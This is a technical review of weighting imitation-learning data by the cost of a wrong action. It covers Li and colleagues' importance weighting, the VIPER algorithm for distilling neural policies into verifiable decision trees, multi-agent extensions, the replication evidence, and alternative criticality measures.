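# Resampling Imitation Data by the Cost of a Wrong Action, Compared with Changing the Learning Objective

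## Why some imitation errors cost more than others

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model, called the student, learns to make decisions by copying another decision-maker, called the teacher (many papers call it the expert or the oracle). The teacher may be a person steering a robot arm, or a neural network that already does the job well. A copy is useful because a person cannot operate a robot indefinitely, and a neural network is hard to inspect. VIPER, an algorithm from 2018, copies a neural network into a decision tree, which is easier to inspect.

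A student is usually fitted by counting the decisions that differ from its teacher's, so a harmless difference counts as much as one that ends the task. The alternative is to give more weight to training examples where a wrong decision does more harm. This requires a way to measure the harm and a choice about where in the fitting procedure to use that measure.

### States, actions and the cost of an action

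*Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Bulitko and Greiner, 2007) illustrates the setting with the example of riding a bicycle. At each time step, the rider faces a state, which consists of the handlebar's angle and the frame's tilt, and chooses an action, which consists of a torque on the handlebar and a shift of body weight. Each time step spent upright earns a reward of 1, and a fall ends the task. The teacher and the student are both policies, which are rules that give an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

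The state value, V(s), is the total future reward expected when the teacher acts from state s onward. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the total expected when someone takes action a in state s and the teacher acts from then on. In tasks that may never end, the total is usually the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that distant rewards count for less and the sum stays finite.

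The cost of an action is the difference between the two:

cost of a in s = V(s) − Q(s,a).

The cost of an action is the reward lost by taking it once and then handing control back to the teacher. If the teacher always picks the same action in a state, that action has zero cost. No action has a negative cost if the teacher is optimal, but when the teacher is mediocre, an action better than the teacher's own can have one.

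Suppose the teacher would keep the bicycle up for another 500 steps, with no discounting. When the bicycle is well balanced, the teacher can correct a clumsy push on the handlebar, so Q is still about 500 and the push loses almost nothing. When the bicycle is close to tipping over, the same push might leave only three steps before the crash, which loses 497 steps. Li and colleagues describe the second case as a "death spiral" from which no later action can recover.

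### Copying by counting mistakes

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) traces it to work by Pomerleau in 1991 and describes it as supervised learning on recorded pairs of the teacher's observations and actions. The student is typically trained to minimise −Σ log π(a|o), where π(a|o) is the probability it gives to the teacher's action a after observation o. If the student picks one action per state, a coarser measure is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the student's action differs from the teacher's and 0 when it matches. Agreement is the share of states in which the two actions match, with every state counted equally.

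A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the student trains only on states the teacher visited. At test time, a small error can take the student into a state unlike any in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to err again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how these errors compound over an episode. The standard remedy is DAgger (data aggregation), published by Ross and others in 2011. DAgger runs the current student, records what the teacher would have done in each state the student reached, adds those answers to the training set, retrains the student on all the data, and repeats. In the early rounds, when the student is still unreliable, DAgger can let the teacher choose many of the actions so that the run does not fail immediately, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. The method requires a teacher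 that can provide an action for any state, which is easy for a neural network but impossible for a person who has only recorded demonstrations.

DAgger corrects which states appear in the training set, but it doesn't weight them by how much a mistake in each one matters. A near-fall and a safe upright position still count as one example each.

### One hundred decisions

Suppose a student is too simple to tell two kinds of state apart, so it must choose the same action, left or right, in all of them. In 90 of the 100 training examples, the teacher goes left, and going right costs 1. In the other 10, the teacher goes right, and going left costs 20.

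| Student's rule | Agreement with the teacher | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 90% | 10, at 20 each | 200 |
| Always right | 10% | 90, at 1 each | 90 |

A fitting procedure that minimises 0-1 loss chooses left because that rule agrees with the expert far more often, even though it costs more than twice as much as going right. The two rules would cost the same if an error in any of the ten rare states cost 9. Above that, going right is better, despite its 10% agreement.

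Weighting each example by the cost of getting it wrong reverses the choice, so a learner that follows the weighted majority goes right. The 90 common examples have a total weight of 90, and the 10 rare ones have a total weight of 200, which is about 69% of the combined 290.

The conflict exists only because the student cannot separate the two kinds of state. With one more input, or one more split in the case of a decision tree, it can match the teacher in all 100 examples, with or without weights. Weights matter when the student cannot match the teacher on every example, which is normally true of a small decision tree that copies a large network.

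There is some evidence in robotics that lower measured error does not always mean better performance. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites the robomimic study, in which the saved version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations could do 50 to 100% worse on the robot than the best saved version. It also cites a community experiment in which the held-out loss of Diffusion Policy, a widely used imitation method, rose while its success in simulation improved. However, *WorldToken* (2026) compares action error with task success for 50 trained policies in the RoboCasa simulator and finds that lower error generally goes with higher success. When the number of demonstrations per task rose from 1,000 to 2,900, both measures improved in all ten matched comparisons. Mismatches can also come from the controller, contact with objects, or how the evaluator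 defines success, and *WorldToken* does not isolate the causes of those it finds.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* also cites a finding that action error correlates better with success when measured only on the task-critical segments of a demonstration. We would expect this if errors elsewhere usually had little effect on success.

### A policy as a classifier

Three researchers at the University of Alberta worked out the case for weighting by cost in the early 2000s. In *Batch reinforcement learning with state importance*, Li, Bulitko and Greiner (2004) treated a policy as a classifier that labels each state with an action, and warned that raising the classifier's accuracy can lower the quality of the policy. Li's master's thesis, *Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gives the longest account, and the 2007 article of the same title tightens the theory.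 Li and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that used cost in tasks with a fixed number of steps and a separate classifier for each step, whereas their own setting has a single classifier for all steps.

Part of the motive came from disappointing results with MR ADORE, a real system that interpreted aerial photographs of forests by using estimated Q-values to choose a sequence of image-processing operations. Li and others tried to improve these choices with boosting, a technique that combines many models to reduce error. Error fell on both training and test images in almost all the experiments, but the resulting policy did not improve for every set of image features and sometimes got worse. Li also cites a backgammon program by Weaver and Baxter whose estimated error fell by about half during training while its share of wins dropped from 0.46 to 0.30. Both cases involve errors in predicted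 values rather than in copied actions, so they are related to imitation errors but are not examples of them.

Li's example for actions is a toy problem about buying a car for resale. The buyer chooses the engine condition (good or poor), then the size (small or large), then the colour (black or white), and collects the resale price. A good engine adds 1,000 to the price, a large body adds 20 and white paint adds 10. Under the best policy, the buyer chooses a large white car with a good engine and earns 1,030.

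The buyer makes a decision in seven states: one for the engine, two for the size (one after each engine choice) and four for the colour. Suppose one student copies the best policy everywhere except at the engine, where it picks the poor one. It agrees with the best policy in six of the seven states (86%) and earns 30. A second student picks the good engine but gets every size and colour wrong. It agrees with the best policy in one state (14%) and earns 1,000.

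### Importance, and what a policy loses

Li and colleagues define the importance of a state, for problems with two actions, as the gap between them:

G*(s) = Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, ā),

where a* is the best action, ā is the other one, and the star on Q means that the best possible policy acts afterwards. With an optimal teacher this is simply the cost of the wrong action. In the car problem the engine decision has an importance of 1,000, each size decision 20 and each colour decision 10. Out of a total importance of 1,080, the first student errs on 1,000 and the second on 80. Weighted in this way the error rates are about 93% and 7%, which puts the two students in the right order.

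The justification is an exact identity, and it is short. Let the student start in state s₀ and take action a₀. By the definition of cost,

V(s₀) = cost(s₀,a₀) + Q(s₀,a₀),

and Q(s₀,a₀) is the expected value of the next reward plus γV(s₁), where s₁ is the state that follows. Now replace V(s₁) in the same way, then V(s₂), and so on. The rewards collected along the way add up to the student's own expected return. What remains on the right-hand side is the sum of the costs. So the student falls short of the teacher by

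loss = Σₛ cost(s, π(s)) · d(s),

where π(s) is the student's action in s and d(s) is the expected number of visits that the student makes to s, discounted by γ. The car problem confirms it. The second student makes six errors with a combined cost of 80, but in one purchase it passes through only one size decision and one colour decision. It loses 20 + 10 = 30, which is exactly the distance from 1,030 to 1,000.

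We can't know d(s) before training because it depends on where the student goes. Li and colleagues replace it with its largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), and minimise the plain sum of costs over states. This makes the problem cost-sensitive classification, in which each training example carries its own penalty for a wrong label. It also means that a high-cost state the student never enters is treated the same as one it enters constantly. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the visits as a refinement. DAgger offers another way to account for them, since it gathers its examples from the student's own runs.

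The identity implies that if the student's errors account for less than a fraction ε of the total importance of all states, its loss is at most ε/(1 − γ) times that total. High agreement gives no comparable guarantee, because for any error rate above zero, there is a problem in which a student with at most that error rate has a loss arbitrarily close to the upper bound.

The construction has N states. In the first, s₁, the right action earns a large reward R*; in the others it earns a small reward r*; wrong actions earn nothing anywhere. Whatever the student does, the next state is s₁ with probability p and one of the others otherwise. The student errs in s₁ alone. With N = 100, p = 0.95, R* = 2,000 and r* = 1, it agrees with the best policy in 99 states of 100 and its loss is about 90% of the bound. (The published formula for the loss contains an extra term for the states where the student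 makes no error. The theorem survives without it, since a large enough R* still does the job.)

This example is a little unfair because the 99% agreement counts states, while the student spends 95% of its time in the one state where it is wrong. Measuring agreement along the student's actual path would reveal the problem. If p is instead 0.01, the student visits all 100 states equally often, so agreement is 99% on either count. With R* set to one million, the student then loses about 99.99% of the available reward. The theorem still requires a student that cannot get s₁ right, since one that could match the teacher everywhere would have no loss under either criterion.

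Li and colleagues limit the theory to two actions. They write that with more than two, one could use the gap between the best and worst actions, but the bounds might be too loose to be useful, and a proper treatment would need a table of costs. VIPER later used a gap of that kind.

### The grid-world experiments

Li tested the idea in a simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells. The agent starts somewhere in the leftmost column and moves diagonally up-right or down-right at each step until it reaches the rightmost column. Each move earns a reward of 2. Li scattered 3,000 penalties of −1 over the grid at random, with 40% of the probability spread evenly and 60% concentrated around the centre. So many decisions hardly matter, but some near the centre matter a good deal.

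From each world Li sampled 1,000 states and worked out the optimal Q-values for them by trying every possible sequence of moves. Of these states 700 served for training and 300 for checking against overfitting. Two neural networks of identical design then learned to copy the best action. One drew its training states evenly. The other drew them by resampling, with

probability of drawing s = G*(s) / Σ G*(s′),

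where the sum runs over the training states. A state in which both moves are equally good has an importance of zero and never comes up. There were ten random worlds with 20 learning sessions in each. That makes 200 sessions, although the thesis gives the total as 400 for each algorithm.

The network trained on resampled data improved its policy substantially faster, and its lead was clearest early in training. It also reduced the average cost of its errors faster, and its results varied less between sessions. Li conjectured that the advantage would grow as importance varied more across states. This seems right, because if every state were equally important, both networks would train on the same distribution.

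The second experiment used a smaller grid, 50 by 50, with 2,000 rewards of 1 instead of the penalties. No optimal Q-values were available, so the agent estimated them by simulation. From each of 500 training states, it tried both moves, followed its current policy to the end of the grid after each, and recorded the average reward. It then labelled each state with the better move, trained a support vector machine classifier on the labels, and repeated the process with that classifier as its new policy. The weighted version repeated each training example in proportion to the estimated difference in reward between the two moves.

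Over 50 runs, the weighted version produced policies with 10 to 20% higher value in the second to fifth rounds, though it did not do better in every run. Both versions made about the same number of errors, but the weighted version made them in states where a wrong action matters less, as the theory would predict.

This evidence is modest because all 50 runs of the second experiment used the same random maze, both experiments had only two actions, and Li designed the worlds so that importance would be concentrated. The experiments do show the mechanism working under controlled conditions. Li also tried resampling on a learner that instead predicts state values and derives its actions from them. In most settings the resulting policies were no worse than those from ordinary training, and in some they were better even though the value predictions were less accurate.

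### Data or objective

In their theory, Li and colleagues change the objective so that the student minimises the sum of its costs instead of the number of its errors. In their grid-world experiments, they leave the fitting algorithm alone and change the data so that an ordinary learner sees high-cost states more often. In general, one can make an imitation learner account for cost either by resampling the training set or by keeping it and changing what the algorithm optimises, most simply by multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

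## Resampling by the worst possible loss: the VIPER algorithm

VIPER ("verifiability via iterative policy extraction") resamples the training set without changing the tree-growing algorithm. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed it to copy a neural network into a decision tree small enough to verify. Verifying a policy means proving that it has some property, such as never missing the ball, in every state of a given set. Trial runs cannot prove this because they cover only the states they encounter.

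### Why small trees

A decision tree consists of threshold tests on the state, such as whether the ball's height is below 12, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf that holds one action. Each leaf therefore covers a box-shaped region of states in which the policy always takes the same action. The question of whether the tree can ever take a dangerous action can be written as sets of linear inequalities, which standard solvers can check. A large network has no such short list of regions, and Bastani and colleagues describe verifying a large network as typically very inefficient, if not infeasible.

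They illustrate the difference with robustness, meaning how far a state can shift before the policy changes its action. For a tree of 769 nodes that plays the video game Pong, computing this took just under 3 seconds per state. For a neural network trained on the same kind of input, a specialised tool, Reluplex, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object that such comparisons are hard to interpret because trees and networks need very different verification software. But when they ran a single tool on networks of different sizes, the simpler networks were much faster to verify, so the case for small students doesn't depend on comparing trees with networks.

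A good tree is hard to learn directly from rewards. Bastani and colleagues tried to do so with an older method, fitted Q iteration, on the standard cart-pole task. In this task, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. After 200,000 practice runs, the method reached a reward of 104.3 out of 200. They therefore trained a neural network first and had a tree imitate it. Ordinary DAgger can do this, but they found that its trees were much larger than necessary. DAgger uses only the teacher's chosen action, although many teachers can also supply a Q-value for every alternative.

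### From the cost of an action to a weight

Bastani and colleagues start with the cost of the student's action. For a task of T steps, without discounting, they define the loss of a student π in state s as

ℓ(s, π) = V(s) − Q(s, π(s)).

Their first lemma is that this loss, summed over the states the student visits, equals the student's expected shortfall in reward. Li and colleagues used the same identity, but with discounting instead of a fixed number of steps.

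CART cannot use this loss as it stands. It takes a list of states with one correct label each and tries to separate the labels, so it has no place for a cost that depends on which wrong label the student picks. Bastani and colleagues get around this by replacing the loss with a simpler upper bound. When the student matches the teacher, the loss is zero. When it doesn't, the loss cannot exceed the cost of the worst action in that state. So

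ℓ(s, π) ≤ w(s) · g(s, π), where w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a).

Here g is the 0-1 loss, the minimum runs over all actions a, and w(s) is the criticality weight. The two sides of the bound are equal when there are two actions. With more than two, the bound counts every mistake in a state as the worst one, so if one wrong action costs 1 and another costs 50, both count as 50.

This looseness lets the weight depend only on the state and the teacher, not on what the student does. We can therefore compute it before fitting anything and attach it to the training example as a fixed value.

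From here the method splits into two versions. Q-DAGGER is the general one and is the subject of the theory. It replaces the 0-1 loss with a convex upper bound, such as the hinge loss, which rises in a straight line as the student's score for the correct action falls. It then runs DAgger with this loss multiplied by w(s). VIPER is the version for decision trees. It leaves the loss inside CART unchanged and draws a new training set in which

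probability of drawing s = w(s) / Σ w(s′),

with the sum running over all the examples collected so far. This has the same form as the rule in Li's grid world, but Li drew from a fixed set of states, whereas VIPER's set grows as the student plays.

### One round of VIPER

VIPER adds one step, the resampling, to each round of DAgger:

1. Run the latest tree for M episodes and add the states it reaches, labelled with the teacher's actions, to the growing dataset D. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the teacher plays.
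2. Compute w(s) for the examples in D and draw a new set D′ in proportion to it.
3. Grow a new tree on D′ with CART.

VIPER trains one tree in each round and, after the last round, returns the tree that performs best in validation. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of 10 episodes each.

VIPER uses each resampled set D′ to train only one tree. The next round samples from D again, so a state left out of one draw can appear in the next, unless its weight is zero.

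When a teacher has no Q-function, as with networks trained by policy gradients, Bastani and colleagues instead use the log-probability that the teacher assigns to each action.

The VIPER paper describes growing a tree on the resampled set D′ as "in expectation equivalent" to growing one with the weighted loss, but its equality between the two averages omits a constant factor. Suppose D contains four states with weights 0, 1, 1 and 8, and a tree makes errors in the two states of weight 1. Its average weighted loss on D is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. In D′, each of these two states comes up with probability 0.1, so the expected error rate is 0.2. The loss is larger by a factor of 2.5, the average weight in D. This factor doesn't affect comparisons between trees within a round, because it is the same for every tree. The equivalence also holds only on average over many resampled sets, because any single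 set repeats some examples and leaves out others.

### What the guarantee covers

DAgger came with a bound on how far the best of its students can fall short of the teacher, and Bastani and colleagues prove a similar one for Q-DAGGER. Leaving aside a remainder that stays bounded up to logarithmic factors, the two are

- DAgger: shortfall ≤ u · T · ε
- Q-DAGGER: shortfall ≤ T · ε′

where u is the largest cost that any action can have in any state. The training loss ε is the lowest average loss that a single policy of the student's type can achieve on the states from all N rounds, and ε′ is the same quantity with each state's loss multiplied by w(s).

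The weights inside ε′ can still be as large as u. But DAgger's bound weights every error by the largest loss possible in any state, while Q-DAGGER's weights each error by the largest loss possible in the state where it happens. Suppose a task has 200 steps, the worst possible error loses all 200 points of reward, and the best available student errs in 1% of states. (For simplicity, we count errors directly instead of using the hinge loss.) If those errors all fall in states with a weight of 1, then ε′ is 0.01 and Q-DAGGER's bound is 2. DAgger's bound is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, which is uninformative because the student can lose at most 200 points. If the errors all fall in states with a weight of 200, both bounds are 400.

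Bastani and colleagues describe this as "provably better performance than DAGGER", which is a little strong, because the smaller upper bound they proved doesn't guarantee a better policy. They do support the claim with a small constructed task in which the 0-1 loss is lower for the worse of two policies and their own loss is lower for the better one.

The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with T² times the square of the largest possible loss. In the 200-step example, this is 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, before constants and logarithms.

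More importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover VIPER. The proof relies on an online learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy, and such guarantees need a convex loss, which decision trees don't have. Bastani and colleagues say so, and call their procedure of fitting a tree to all the data in each round a heuristic. In the NeurIPS (2018) reviews of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, one reviewer asked for a discussion of how the heuristics affect the theoretical result. For trees, then, the theory is a reason to try the weight, but experiments are needed to find out whether it works.

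### The Pong comparison

The main experiment used the Atari game Pong, in which a player scores 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost, over 21 points. The teacher was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from screen images, and it won every point. The trees instead used a few numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball and the paddle.

Bastani and colleagues ran VIPER and DAgger with maximum tree depths from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest tree that reached each level of reward. They give three of the results in figures:

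| Reward reached | VIPER (nodes) | DAgger (nodes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 | 27 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 | 10 |

They describe VIPER's trees as consistently an order of magnitude smaller. That is true at rewards of 20 and 21, but at a reward of 0 the factor is only about four. The comparison at 0 may be slightly unfair to VIPER, because the smallest depth in the experiment was 4, which allows up to 31 nodes, and a smaller tree might also have reached that reward.

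Their explanation is that VIPER prioritises accuracy in critical states. This is plausible for Pong, where the choice of move matters little while the ball is travelling away from the paddle but a lot just before it arrives. A tree with few nodes is too small to reproduce both the teacher's unimportant movements and its essential ones.

Because VIPER's perfect tree is smaller than DAgger's, it is also faster to verify. Checking robustness at one state took under 3 seconds for VIPER's tree, compared with 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's.

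However, Bastani and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between training runs. Each number in the table is the size of the smallest tree that reached a target, so one lucky or unlucky run could change it a lot. The factor of 27 at a reward of 20, listed between factors of 4 and 10, may partly be noise, and we would need repeated runs to tell.

### Cart-pole and the proofs

The other experiments show what small trees are good for, but they don't test the effect of the weight, because none includes an unweighted tree for comparison.

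On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes (a single test and two leaves) earned the full reward of 200. The Z3 solver then proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up, though only for the first ten time steps and with a linear approximation of the physics. Neither the original network nor its tree was stable, so Bastani and colleagues had to switch to a different teacher, a classical control method with stability guarantees, to prove that a controller brings the pole back to rest. This second proof covers a small region around the upright position.

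In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that got the maximum score in testing. The solver Z3 nevertheless found that the tree can lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs, adding one node at the top of the tree or making the paddle slightly longer, and Z3 proved that with either one the tree never loses. The network that the tree imitated had not failed in this situation, but there was no way to know whether it failed in others.

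The VIPER paper also reports a tree that copies a network controlling the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it needed 9,757 nodes, so imitation doesn't always produce a small model.

One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that verification requires only a decision tree, regardless of the loss used to grow it. The reviewer also asked how much of the difference in tree size was due to the loss. Much of the later work on VIPER leaves this question open.

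### Several students at once

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends VIPER to tasks with several agents, each of which needs its own tree. This is difficult because the harm from one agent's mistake depends on what the other agents are doing.

They propose two algorithms, IVIPER and MAVIPER. IVIPER treats each agent separately. It computes the weight for one agent from how much that agent's worst action would lose if all the others acted as their teachers would. MAVIPER averages this loss over all the actions the other agents might take. It also grows the trees together, one level at a time. Before choosing a split, it predicts which action each agent's finished tree would take and discards the examples in which too few agents would act correctly. The reasoning is that one agent's correct action achieves little if its teammates act wrongly.

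Milani and colleagues tested both algorithms in three simulated games, with ten random seeds for each. In one game, two defenders must cover two targets to hide the real one from an adversary. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's defenders succeeded in 33% of episodes and MAVIPER's in 77%. In another game, three agents must spread out over three targets without colliding, and MAVIPER's teams did best at every tree depth.

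These experiments are more careful than the Pong comparison, but they do not isolate the effect of the weight. In an ablation (an experiment that removes one component at a time), performance fell when IVIPER's resampling replaced MAVIPER's, but this compares two ways of resampling. The only baseline without resampling, Imitation DT, also learns only from the teacher's episodes, not the student's own runs. When it does worse than IVIPER, either difference could be responsible.

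In the game with three targets, teams of IVIPER trees beat Imitation DT when the trees had a maximum depth of 2, but the two did about equally well at depths of 4 and 6. We would expect this if weights matter most when the student is too small to match its teacher, although missing student runs might produce a similar pattern.

*Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) describes HYDRAVIPER, a later algorithm from an overlapping group. HYDRAVIPER averages the teachers' Q-values over a team and sets the weight to the gap in that average between the team's intended joint action and its worst one. Every agent on the team then learns from the same resampled set, and the trees grow independently. In the game with three targets, HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER (average penalties of 144.5 and 144.4, where lower is better) and took 206 seconds instead of 21,189. IVIPER's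 penalty was 160.9 and the teacher's was 122.7, with 95% confidence intervals of less than 5 either way.

Joint weights take more computation as the team grows, because the number of joint actions to check increases exponentially with team size. In a simulation of seven traffic lights in Ingolstadt, splitting the lights into two teams cut the number of joint actions for the larger team from 1,944 to 72 without hurting performance.

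More elaborate weights did not always help. On two simulated traffic corridors, MAVIPER had longer average queues than the simpler IVIPER, though the confidence intervals overlap. HYDRAVIPER had the shortest queues on both, but it also collects data and selects its final trees differently from the other two. Imitation DT, again the baseline without resampling, did much worse than the rest, but it also doesn't use student runs.

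### With and without the weight

Researchers have rarely isolated how much VIPER's weighting helps. This requires comparing two sets of students that have the same teacher, size and training schedule, and differ only in whether their training examples are weighted.

The evidence is clearer for the problem that the weight is meant to solve. Cichocki's (2025) bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, used unweighted DAgger to train trees to balance a pendulum on a cart for up to 10,000 steps. One tree scored perfectly, but a few rounds later, a tree with a very similar structure and similarly low training error scored 597. Cichocki suggests that a good tree never lets the pendulum come close to falling, so DAgger stops collecting examples of near-falls and the next tree handles them badly. That tree often lets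 the pendulum fall, which supplies the missing examples, and the score recovers. In a swimming task, where the episode cannot end early, the score dropped like this only once, right after the first round.

Giving near-falls more weight should reduce these drops, but only if the dataset already contains some, because reweighting can't add states that nobody has visited.

In an undated online article that shares the original paper's title, *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, an independent programmer reproduces part of VIPER. The programmer passed the weights to the tree-growing algorithm instead of resampling, and obtained perfect trees for cart-pole and simplified Pong. The article notes that VIPER adds the weight to the original DAgger and lets the teacher play only in the first round, whereas DAgger phases the teacher out gradually. The programmer reports that both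 changes improved performance but gives no numbers. If the teacher's schedule also affects performance, it could account for some of the gap in the original Pong comparison, since Bastani and colleagues describe their baseline only as DAgger with the 0-1 loss.

The programmer also found a mistake in a printed verification formula. It joins a list of conditions with "or" instead of "and", which makes the formula trivially true. A NeurIPS reviewer had raised the same point. The mistake does not affect the weight.

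*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) challenges the Pong result most directly. Its system, INTERPRETER, copies neural networks into trees of up to 64 nodes and can run with or without VIPER's weight. On Atari Pong, trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well on average with or without the weight. Kohler and colleagues write that this contradicts the original claim. On a set of simple control tasks, the weighted and unweighted versions also reduced the weighted loss, which the weight is meant to lower, by similar amounts.

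They offer three possible reasons. The weight may not help when the teacher's Q-values are poor. Their trees, unlike VIPER's, could also compare two features in one test, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's. They also limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth.

The second reason seems plausible to us. A tree that can test the distance between paddle and ball directly needs far fewer nodes to play Pong. If it can already follow the teacher closely, weighting has few errors to shift between states. The experiment would then show that a well-designed student doesn't need weighting, but not whether weighting helps an ordinary tree. The test was also small, with three to five runs per experiment. In addition, the weight formula printed by Kohler and colleagues has an average of the Q-values where VIPER has V(s). If this is a plain average over the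 actions, the formula ranks states differently from VIPER's weight whenever there are more than two actions.

The larger 2025 study, by many of the same researchers, supports the opposite conclusion. Kohler and colleagues copied networks into about 40,000 small policies of fifteen types: ordinary trees of various sizes, trees with combined features, linear rules and small neural networks. A switch in their algorithm turns the weight on or off and changes nothing else. On four Atari games, the weighted version performed best.

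This is the largest test of the weight so far, but only a small part of its 40,000 policies bears on the question. About 35,000 come from simple control tasks, where students almost always matched the teacher anyway. In those tasks, the unweighted students also learned from two kinds of teacher, while the weighted ones learned from only one. Another 5,000 or so come from robot simulations with continuous actions, where the researchers could not use the weight. The Atari games account for about 400 policies, with five repetitions of each setting. The paper reports the Atari result only in a graph that combines all fifteen types of student, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from trees. The algorithm also weights the examples instead of resampling them, so the study supports weighting by criticality more than resampling in particular.

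Differences in the quality of the Q-values could explain why the two studies reached different results. In the 2025 Atari experiments, as in the original Pong comparison, the teacher was a deep Q-network, so the weights came from Q-values it had learned. In the 2024 Atari experiments, the teacher had no Q-function, and the weights came from the logarithms of its action probabilities. Some of the 2024 control tasks used deep Q-networks, but these had not finished learning. The weights therefore helped in both Atari experiments with a trained Q-function and made no difference where the Q-values were unreliable or replaced by a substitute. However, the three experiments also differ in other ways, so they cannot establish that the quality of the Q-values caused the different results.

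Kohler and colleagues may already have published the data for a cleaner answer. They grew ordinary trees of fixed sizes on Pong and three other games, from the same teacher, with and without the weight. Their supplementary material includes the individual measurements, so someone could separate the trees from the other students and compare them directly.

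## Estimating how critical a state is

The conflicting Atari results suggest that a criticality weight can be no more reliable than the Q-values used to compute it. The formula for the weight also matters. VIPER uses the gap in Q-value between the teacher's action and the worst alternative, but several other formulas also reduce a state's Q-values to one number. Most of them come from research on explaining trained agents or speeding up their training, and researchers only later tried them as weights for imitation.

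### Four formulas for the same Q-values

For a state s with n available actions, the common measures are

- best minus worst: max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)
- best minus average: max Q(s,a) − (1/n) Σ Q(s,a)
- best minus second best: max Q(s,a) − the second-highest Q(s,a)
- variance: the average squared distance between Q(s,a) and its mean over the n actions

*From Actions to Words* (2025) describes HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that uses the gap between a state's highest and lowest Q-values to pick short clips of an agent's behaviour to show to people. This gap equals VIPER's weight whenever the teacher takes the action with the highest Q-value.

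Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted people to see how a robot acts in its most important states before deciding whether to trust it. They call a state critical if acting at random there would be much worse than acting optimally, so how critical a state is can be measured by the gap between the value of the best action and the average value of all available actions.

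A later variant of HIGHLIGHTS, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) credits to Huber and others, estimates how critical a state is by the gap between the best and second-best actions. This gap is large only when the best action is clearly better than every alternative.

The variance comes from Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*. They start from the uncertainty about the total future reward R and ask how much of it disappears once we know the action:

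Var(R) − average over a of Var(R | a) = variance over a of Q(s,a).

The two sides are equal because the total variance of R is the average variance within each action plus the variance between the actions' means, and those means are the Q-values. Karino and colleagues treat every action as equally likely. In their test maze, a column of cliffs had a single gap, and the cell in that gap had the highest variance. An agent that explored less in high-variance states found the shortest path after a median of 6,450 steps, compared with 22,815 for ordinary exploration.

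With two actions, the choice of formula hardly matters. If the actions differ by g, the four measures are g, g/2, g and g²/4, which all rank states in the same order. But using the variance as a weight exaggerates the differences, because a gap ten times as large gets a hundred times the weight.

With three actions, the measures can give completely different results. In a state with Q-values of 100, 98 and 10, the gap between best and worst is 90, but the gap between best and second best is only 2. The average is 69.3, so the gap between best and average is 30.7, and the variance is about 1,761. The table compares this state with two others.

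| Q-values in the state | Best − worst | Best − average | Best − second best | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 98, 10 (one bad action) | 90 | 30.7 | 2 | 1,761 |
| 100, 40, 40 (one good action) | 60 | 40 | 60 | 800 |
| 100, 50, 0 (evenly spaced) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1,667 |

Each column ranks the three states in a different order. The state with one bad action ranks first by variance, second by best minus worst, and last by the other two measures.

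The right order depends on which mistakes the student will make. If it picks among the wrong actions at random, the weight should be the average gap between the best action and the wrong ones. This equals the gap between the best value and the average over all n actions, multiplied by n/(n − 1), and is 46 for the first state. If the student mostly confuses the two best actions, the gap between those two is a better weight, and the first state gets very little. VIPER's gap to the worst action is the cautious choice when we don't know how the student will err.

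The number of actions also affects the average and the variance. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car on an empty, straight road. Most small changes of speed or direction are harmless, but a sudden turn of the wheel sends the car into a wall. If one action in three lowers the return by 100 and the others have no effect on it, the gap between the best action and the average is 33. If only one action in 100 does, the gap is 1. The gap between the best and worst actions is 100 in both cases.

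Spielberg and Azaria suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent takes it. The straight road would then be even less critical for a good driver, who almost never swerves. That may match what people mean by a critical state, but an inaccurate student might swerve where its teacher would not.

### Teachers without Q-values

When Bastani and colleagues use a teacher's log-probabilities in place of Q-values, the weight is the log-probability of the teacher's action minus the log-probability of the action the teacher is least likely to take.

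The substitution has a good justification for one kind of teacher. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximises its reward plus α times the entropy of its action choice, a measure of how random the choice is. The best policy under this objective satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / α,

where Q and V also count the future entropy bonus. A difference between two log-probabilities is therefore a difference between two Q-values divided by α. The constant α doesn't affect resampling because it cancels when we convert the weights into probabilities.

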